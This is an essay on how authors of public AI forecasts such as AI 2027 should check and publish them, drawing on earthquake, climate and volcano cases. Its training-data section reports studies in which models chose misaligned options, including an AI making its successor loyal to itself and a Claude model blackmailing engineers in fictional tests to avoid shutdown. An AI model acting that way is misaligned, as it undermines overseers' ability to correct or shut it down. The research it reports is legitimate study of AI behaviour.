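Huang reports that Kokotajlo replied to her post, saying that his team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events that much. He said the team would publish recommendations later, because they would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people exerting influence behind the scenes. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and asked why the team had not waited and released everything together.

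Delaying AI 2027 until recommendations were ready would have taken 15 months, almost half of the 33 months of warning. The recommendations came in July 2026 with AI 2040, which called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Recommendations can also make a forecast less clear, as the paid consultant complained about AI 2040.

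The authors could meet Huang's request without recommending anything, however. If they thought a treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe from, say, 40% to 20%, they could publish both figures. Each would still be a prediction, and readers would see that the outcome depends on what people do. The team's November 2026 update took a small step towards this by making its dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

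### Whether race stories encourage a race

Two governments that would both rather develop AI slowly may still race if each expects the other to, so a story about a race could help start one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have promoted such a story since about 2017 to win contracts and avoid regulation. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

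The article gives fairly good evidence that AI 2027 misdescribes China. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Some Chinese executives say they want AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In AI 2027, the Chinese government starts centralising computing power in mid-2026, but it had made no concerted move to do so when the article appeared that year.

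The evidence that race stories change what governments do is much weaker. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's account, and it concerns an official policy rather than a forecast.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this worry keeps him up at night a bit. He expected AI companies to cite AI 2027 to raise money and to explain why they had to cut corners on safety. But he thought they would find another excuse without it, and that the public needed to know. He compared staying silent to seeing a bus head for a cliff and telling nobody for fear that the driver would accelerate.

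History supports Kokotajlo's point about the excuse. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Kokotajlo's defence is weaker for investors and officials who had not already made up their minds. Vice President JD Vance indicated in a 2025 interview that he had read AI 2027. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. The interview doesn't show that the story changed his mind.

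Researchers could look for pitch decks or official memos that cite AI 2027 as a reason for a decision, though companies seldom publish such documents. Counting how often members of Congress mentioned an AI race before and after April 2025 would prove little, because such talk was common long before. An experiment would be better. Researchers could give some Americans the full story and others a version with everything about China removed, then ask both groups whether they support a treaty. They could model the shorter version on a Chinese news article that presented a timeline of AI 2027 with the same omissions.

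AI 2027 might encourage a race or discourage one, since racing kills almost everyone in the story. The charge that it encourages a race is plausible but so far unproven. It is still a good reason to ask specialists on China to check the story's claims about Chinese plans, because acting on a false belief about a rival's plans can lead the rival to adopt them.

### Readers' distress

The climate scientist who proposed expert review told Kokotajlo that there seemed to be good evidence that such scenarios can harm people's mental health. The public evidence about AI 2027 itself is mostly anecdotal. Huang mentions a friend in AI safety who found it depressing and discouraging. The UC Merced experiment found that nearer dates did not significantly increase alarm, but that result may not hold for a vivid story about extinction.

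A forecast can distress readers even when its authors did nothing wrong. A patient who receives a correct diagnosis may be very upset and still be glad to know. Review helps when the distress comes from a mistake. In April 2025, AI 2027's timeline model gave people who relied on it more reason to panic than the corrected version would have. Review does not reduce fear of the parts that are right, and Kokotajlo may be correct that approval from sceptics would increase that fear.

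Reviewers who understand computer models have no special knowledge of anxiety. Kokotajlo asked the climate scientist how his team could help people react in a healthy way, and hoped the slowdown ending had helped. Another participant in the discussion mentioned a list of mental health resources for people worried about AI. Linking to it would have taken the team almost no effort and would not have changed any predictions.

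### Stories as training data

Companies train AI models on internet text, so the models may learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from stories about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One used ordinary web text, and another used the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

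They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, taken from a passage in AI 2027, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers or to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
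|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on familiar situations and none on the others. Filtering out discussion of AI made a bigger difference, but the filter removed far more than frightening stories. After the researchers trained the models further to be helpful assistants, the version with extra bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. Bad examples added late in training had a more lasting effect, however. The benefit of good examples also lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text.

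A single forecast is tiny compared with the bad examples added during the main stage of training, which came to 5 billion tokens, as much text as 100,000 stories of 50,000 tokens each. The story form may not be especially effective either. One of the researchers commented under the LessWrong post *Alignment Pretraining* that long stories about good AIs had worked less well than the main set of documents, probably because they contained less information per page.

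Companies have tried similar training on larger models, with mixed results. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained separate copies of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents or 230,000 of the bad ones, then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code. The copies still differed on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but on average they did not differ significantly when tested as agents.

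Anthropic's researchers had more success with good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They suspected that it was falling back on expectations about AI learned from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This supports the idea that stories affect a model's behavior, but it doesn't measure the harm done by frightening ones.

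Later training can also undo such lessons. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about shipping dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. The model then learned the job from 8,192 examples. When the examples were consistent with both following the charter and maximising profit, the model later followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. That fell to 13% when the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit.

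Kokotajlo was not much troubled by this criticism. He told jasmi.news that developers should remove AI 2027 from their training data, but that nobody should trust an AI whose loyalty depends on whether they did. He compared this to finding raccoons in a moon rocket's machinery, where people should remove the raccoons but still not board the rocket.

He is right that developers bear most of the responsibility, since they choose the data and can test the result. But if companies are as careless as he fears, they may release an unsafe model anyway, and then even a small contribution to the danger matters. The experiments so far suggest that AI 2027's contribution is very small, and that adding good examples works better than suppressing warnings. Authors could still add a machine-readable tag to their stories so that developers can easily filter them out.

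### How sure a forecaster should be

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists bear some responsibility for the consequences of their claims. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

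A simple calculation shows how this applies to warnings. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *A* the harm of a false alarm, and *S* the harm of staying silent about a real danger. Warning people does less expected harm than silence if

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *S*).

If silence would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the forecaster should speak once *p* exceeds 10%. If the two are equally harmful, she should wait until it exceeds 50%. She therefore has to weigh the duty to warn and the duty not to alarm together. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to publish. Huang's objection also affects this decision, because if readers can do nothing about the danger, silence does them less harm, which weakens the case for a frightening warning.

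Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report its probability and let others decide what to do, much as Jordan recommends for earthquakes. That is good advice, but Rudner had already pointed out that someone must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to state that probability. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, showed that scientists make such decisions earlier still. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat livers before anyone could calculate a risk. Lifland and Jurkovic likewise had to choose curves and decide when to stop testing their code before their model could produce a date.

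Douglas later argued, convincingly I think, that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence. Forecasters respect that limit when they spend another two weeks testing a model because readers might plan their lives around its forecast. If they cut a 30% estimate to 10% because 30% would frighten people, they misreport what they believe, however kind the motive. The officials who tried to reassure L'Aquila's residents showed how dangerous such kindness can be. Raising the estimate to spur people into action is dishonest for the same reason.

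Forecasters can do a lot to soften a forecast without changing the estimate. They can write calmly, leave out a gruesome scene, or put the chance that nothing happens by 2027 in the first paragraph. But leaving out a caveat hides how weak the evidence is. A warning about guesswork in the timeline model might have led some outsiders to dismiss it, as Lifland feared, but they were entitled to know about the guesswork when deciding how much to trust the model.

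## Publication rules compared across the cases

Readers learned late that AI 2027's timeline model relied on guesswork, but readers of other forecasts have often waited longer to learn of worse faults. The table compares nine cases. Times in the last column are measured from public release unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Who checked it before release | Who could stop it | Main fault | Who identified it | Time until the public heard |
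|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady's earthquake prediction, 1979–81 | No formal review | No outside body | No sound basis for the dates and sizes | The US evaluation council | Over a year |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Almost 100 scientists, and Science's reviewers | Science for the paper, Parade's editors for the article | Cooling too severe | Scientists with a better climate model | Two to three years |
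| Browning's earthquake prediction, 1990 | No formal review | No outside body | No basis for the date | The US evaluation council | Five months after officials first asked |
| IPCC's glacier date, 2007 | Experts and governments | Governments | Glaciers gone by 2035 | Two reviewers before release, later a blogger and journalists | More than two years |
| L'Aquila reassurance, 2009 | Nobody, as the scientists had not yet met | The official's own department | Claim that tremors reduced the danger | Nobody in public | Not before the earthquake, six days later |
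| "The Uninhabitable Earth", 2017 | Researchers gave interviews | The magazine | Errors about satellites and crops, and no probabilities | Sixteen climate scientists | Within five days |
| AI 2027, 2025 | More than 100 commenters | The authors | Bug and fixed assumptions in the timeline model | A physicist with a blog | Two to three months |
| Citrini memo, 2026 | Proofreaders | The authors | No probability, and loose economics | Critics in finance and government | Two days for the economics, five for the probability |
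| AI 2040, 2026 | A paid consultant | The authors | Unclear which events the authors wanted | The consultant | Same day |

In two of these cases, someone pointed out the fault before release and the authors published anyway. But the AI Futures Project published its consultant's objection on launch day, while the doubts about the glacier date did not become public for more than two years. Publishing an objection helps readers even when the authors don't act on it.

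The waiting times also reflect how hard each fault was to find. Climate scientists could correct a magazine article from what they already knew, and titotal needed only AI 2027's published code and text. Thompson and Schneider needed a three-dimensional climate model to correct the nuclear winter estimate, so no reviewer could have supplied their result in October 1983, however long the review.

### Urgency, scores and experts

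In L'Aquila, the earthquake came six days after the reassurance, so a month of checking would have been useless. The same delay would have mattered little for AI 2027, which came out 33 months before the end of the year in its title, or for Sagan's warning about arsenals that governments had been building for decades.

Some forecasts are also easier to score than others. By 6 December 1990, it was clear that Browning's predicted earthquake had not come, but this alone was weak evidence against his forecast. The chance of no earthquake was 50% if he was right and almost 100% if the seismologists were right, so the result favoured the seismologists by only about two to one. The fact that similar tides had not triggered earthquakes before was much stronger evidence against him.

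People need many results to judge a forecaster. Some of AI 2027's predictions can be checked soon. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by a prediction that only 4% of people will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, noting that climate change had recently scored 1%. But superintelligence can first arrive only once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting when it will.

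Seismologists, volcanologists and climate scientists have expert bodies that officials recognise. AI has specialists who can check code, citations and claims about chips, but no accepted authority on when superintelligence will arrive. Rules from other fields will probably work for AI only where they don't depend on such an authority.

### The American government's peer review bulletin

In December 2004, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a bulletin telling federal agencies to obtain peer review of "influential scientific information" before releasing it (Federal Register, 2005). Information is influential if an agency can reasonably expect it to have a "clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions". The definition covers narrative and audiovisual material, so an agency cannot avoid review by telling its forecast as a story.

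This is weaker than a journal's peer review. The agency usually picks the reviewers, and its officials still decide whether to publish. Reviewers are supposed to judge the science, not policy questions such as how much precaution to build into an analysis.

Stricter rules apply to a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The agency must exclude its own scientists from the review, with a narrow exception, and give reviewers enough information to understand the data and assumptions. It must publish the reviewers' names, their report and its written response, but it need not say who made which comment.

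Agencies can skip review for time-sensitive health and safety information, some national security matters, and financial information. An agency head with a compelling reason can also postpone a review until after release. Under these rules, the reassurance at L'Aquila might have been exempt as time-sensitive information, and a government version of the Citrini memo might have been exempt as financial information. In *OMB’s Second Draft of Peer Review Bulletin Creates New Problems*, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the financial exemption and could see no reason for it except that businesses wanted it.

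The original draft was more controversial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, critics feared that OMB would run a centralised system that politicians or regulated companies could manipulate. The revised version left agencies much of the discretion to decide what counts as influential. That reduces OMB's control, but it also lets an agency avoid review by playing down the importance of its own report.

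The bulletin does not bind private authors, so it would apply to AI 2027 only if an agency published the forecast's claims as its own official findings. The forecast would then probably fall under the stricter rules, because it is novel and controversial. The bulletin exempts opinions that an agency clearly labels as an individual's, but an agency could hardly claim that exemption for findings it had adopted.

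Private authors could still follow the bulletin in matching the amount of checking to a work's likely effect, releasing urgent work first and having it reviewed straight afterwards, and answering reviewers in writing. The bulletin also recommends having experts review a model's inputs and structure before anyone runs it. The AI 2027 team asked its specialist forecasters only about the inputs.

### Volcanologists in a crisis

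Volcanologists often have to issue warnings within hours, and their rules are voluntary. *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999) sets out guidelines for the International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI), which it describes as "neither policeman nor judge".

They wanted colleagues to review every estimate of danger, even if they only had time to discuss it during a lull. Scientists should give probabilities instead of words such as "soon", and never deliberately exaggerate or understate a hazard. They should present the worst case alongside milder ones, give a probability for each, and revise a warning promptly when the evidence changes.

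The guidelines recommend ignoring pseudo-scientists' predictions unless they cause serious public anxiety. In that case, the guidelines advise scientists to publish a careful rebuttal without attacking the person and, in extreme cases, to convene a respected panel. Newhall and colleagues cite the report on Browning for this, but that report recommended responding sooner, while press coverage was still growing.

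The guidelines also advised scientists to speak to the public with a single voice. Each team member would estimate the probability of each outcome, and everyone would agree to support the combined forecast. Geist and Garcia (2000), in *Role of science and independent research during volcanic eruptions*, replied that experts can legitimately differ in their interpretations, and that the guidelines treated outside scientists as a burden. They pointed out that people outside the official hazards team made many important observations of the mountainside's collapse at Mount St. Helens in 1980.

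They also complained that Newhall and colleagues had described past problems without naming the volcanoes or the people, so nobody could tell whether a rule dealt with a common problem or one personal quarrel. The guidelines' drafting committee answered in a *Reply* (2000) that it welcomed discussion and had invited comments since late 1996.

The L'Aquila trial led to a broader revision. A group began work on new guidelines in 2013, and Giordano (2015) announced them in *Document by the IAVCEI Task Group on Crisis Protocols*. IAVCEI's online summary (2020) covers scientists' legal liability and their relations with officials and the press. *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises* (2022) adds that scientists can justify their actions after an eruption if they documented their work and followed procedures drawn up before the unrest began.

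AI forecasters could immediately adopt the advice on probabilities, revision and record-keeping, but the advice to speak with a single voice suits them much less. People living below a volcano may need one clear instruction within hours, and a local observatory is usually responsible for advising on it. Nobody has that responsibility for AI, and readers planning the next few years benefit from knowing that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were three years apart. AI 2027 hid that difference from most of its readers by telling one story on behalf of authors who disagreed.

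A more useful suggestion here from the volcanologists is that a visiting scientist who cannot accept the local team's view should first ask to explain the disagreement when the team presents that view. This is similar to a commissioned critique, except that the critic makes the request.

### Japan's licensed forecasters

Japan's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952, English version from Japanese Law Translation) requires anyone who provides forecasts of weather, floods, tsunamis or earthquake shaking to get permission from the Japan Meteorological Agency. Only the agency may issue warnings, apart from exceptions the cabinet sets. Anyone who breaks either rule faces a fine of up to 500,000 yen, and the agency can publish the offender's name.

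Applicants must have suitable staff and equipment, and a forecaster who has passed a state examination must make the weather predictions. The agency explains in *Forecasting Service Licensing* that forecasts without a technical basis could cause confusion and damage if they spread widely. The rules also cover foreign companies that forecast Japan's weather for users there. The Japan Weather Association reports that an amendment in force since 29 May 2026 clarified the procedures for these companies and the measures against violations.

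Licensing suits weather forecasting because results arrive within days, so examiners know which methods work. Examiners of AI forecasters would have no comparable record and would probably fall back on prevailing opinion, which in 2023 favored dates decades later than Kokotajlo's. A ban on private warnings would have prevented AI 2027 from being published.

The Japanese law also seems not to cover some of the predictions that frighten people most. It defines a forecast as a prediction based on the results of observation. Ryo Tatsuki based *The Future I Saw* on dreams, so the comic probably needed no licence, even though it started a rumour that led airlines to cut flights. If governments licensed AI forecasts in the same way, an author could avoid the rules by calling the work fiction.

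### What a government could compel

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security. Blocking a forecast based on public information would be even harder to justify.

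Financial newsletters have some protection too. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man who had lost his registration as an investment adviser keep publishing general investment newsletters, because the law on advisers exempts genuine publications. The Citrini memo would probably qualify for the same exemption.

A law requiring authors to print a probability would be less drastic than a ban, but American courts also limit laws that compel people to speak. Courts are more tolerant of required factual disclosures in advertising, but AI 2027 is not an advertisement. The government has much more freedom to set rules for its own reports, as OMB did, so rules for private authors would have to be mainly voluntary.

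### Six voluntary rules

The table tests six possible rules against known faults. The times are rough estimates for a forecast the size of AI 2027.

| Rule | Would have prevented or exposed | Would have missed | Extra time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the probability and median year at the top | The Citrini memo's missing 10–15%, and AI 2027's medians in a footnote | The bug in AI 2027's code | Hours, or days if the authors disagree |
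| List the reviewers and what each of them saw | How few people had read AI 2027's timeline supplement | The glacier date, which reviewers had seen and questioned | A day or two |
| Have someone audit the model separately | AI 2027's bug, and the graph that did not match its model | The overstated citation, and the year in the title | About two weeks |
| Publish a commissioned critique | AI 2027's weakly supported 10% shrinkage, and the memo's "Ghost GDP" | AI 2040's misprint about world GDP, which appeared despite a paid critic | Two to four weeks |
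| Keep a dated correction log | Confusion about how AI 2027's dates had moved | Every error, until someone reports it | None |
| Scale checking to planned publicity | Thin checking of AI 2027's model before a large launch | The Citrini memo, whose reception surprised its authors | None for a small release, about a month for a large one |

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so a team that followed all six rules might publish about four weeks later. For AI 2027, that delay would have been 3% of the 33 months.

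**Probabilities.** A percentage is useful only if readers know whether it refers to the whole story or to its general outcome. Authors should therefore state which event the percentage refers to, and each give their own median if they disagree. The figures also need to appear in the video and the press release, because a note on AI 2027's website did little to inform journalists.

Displaying a number prominently can also spread an error. If the team had put the uncorrected median from AI 2027's simpler model at the top of the page, more people would have remembered a date that corrections later moved by more than two years. Authors who take a number from a model should have the model audited first.

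A recommendation should also include probabilities, because people deciding whether to support a plan need to know how likely it is to happen and how likely catastrophe would be if it did. Rodriguez and Cox report on the Effective Altruism Forum that the AI 2040 team gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happens.

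A list of reviewers and what each one read helps most if the authors write it before release. The AI 2027 team would then have noticed that almost nobody had read the timeline supplement, and could have asked someone to read it. A similar list in Parade could have shown what each of Sagan's 100 scientists had examined, though not whether they agreed with him. Some reviewers, such as congressional staff, may not want their names published, so authors could give their job descriptions instead.

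**Model audits.** METR's measurements came out so shortly before AI 2027 that a full audit of the final version would have delayed publication. The team could have shortened the delay by having an auditor check the code earlier with provisional figures and then check only the changes. The auditor would also need to confirm that every published graph comes from the model. An audit cannot settle whether an assumption is right, but it can show how much the forecast date depends on it.

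A commissioned critique should come from someone who expects to disagree. According to the Federal Register, the National Academy of Sciences recruits reviewers with strong opinions as a final test of its reports. Gary Marcus would have been an obvious choice for AI 2027. Authors who don't trust themselves to choose a tough critic could let an outside organisation choose one, as the bulletin allows federal agencies to do. They should still agree in advance to publish whatever the critic writes.

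A correction log should record changes of mind as well as mistakes, with the old figure beside the new one. With such a log, reporters could have compared Kokotajlo's January 2026 median with his April 2025 median instead of with the year in the title. A log won't reach people who never return to the page, so authors should also announce major corrections wherever they promoted the forecast.

A rule that requires review when publicity is planned suits launches such as that of AI 2040, which the AI Futures Project shared with Axios before its release, but it fails when a small post spreads unexpectedly. Authors could cover that case by promising to arrange a review as soon as a forecast passes, say, 100,000 readers. The federal bulletin similarly requires an agency that postpones a review to carry it out as soon as practicable.

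### Who follows such rules

No professional body appears to have issued a code for AI forecasts like the volcanologists' guidelines, and the official guidance from 2025 and 2026 does not cover what private authors publish. President Trump's 2025 order on unlikely scenarios binds only federal employees, though it would presumably cover a government forecast about AI. The 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues is written for officials who use AI forecasts.

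Some authors already follow parts of the list. The AI Futures Project posted corrections to AI 2027 and commissioned a critique of AI 2040. The Centre for Future Generations named most of its reviewers but gave no probabilities. The Citrini memo followed almost none of the list when it was first published.

Journalists could encourage more authors to follow these rules, because authors who want a large audience usually want press coverage. A reporter who receives an early copy could ask for the median year, the list of reviewers and any commissioned critique before agreeing to write about the forecast.
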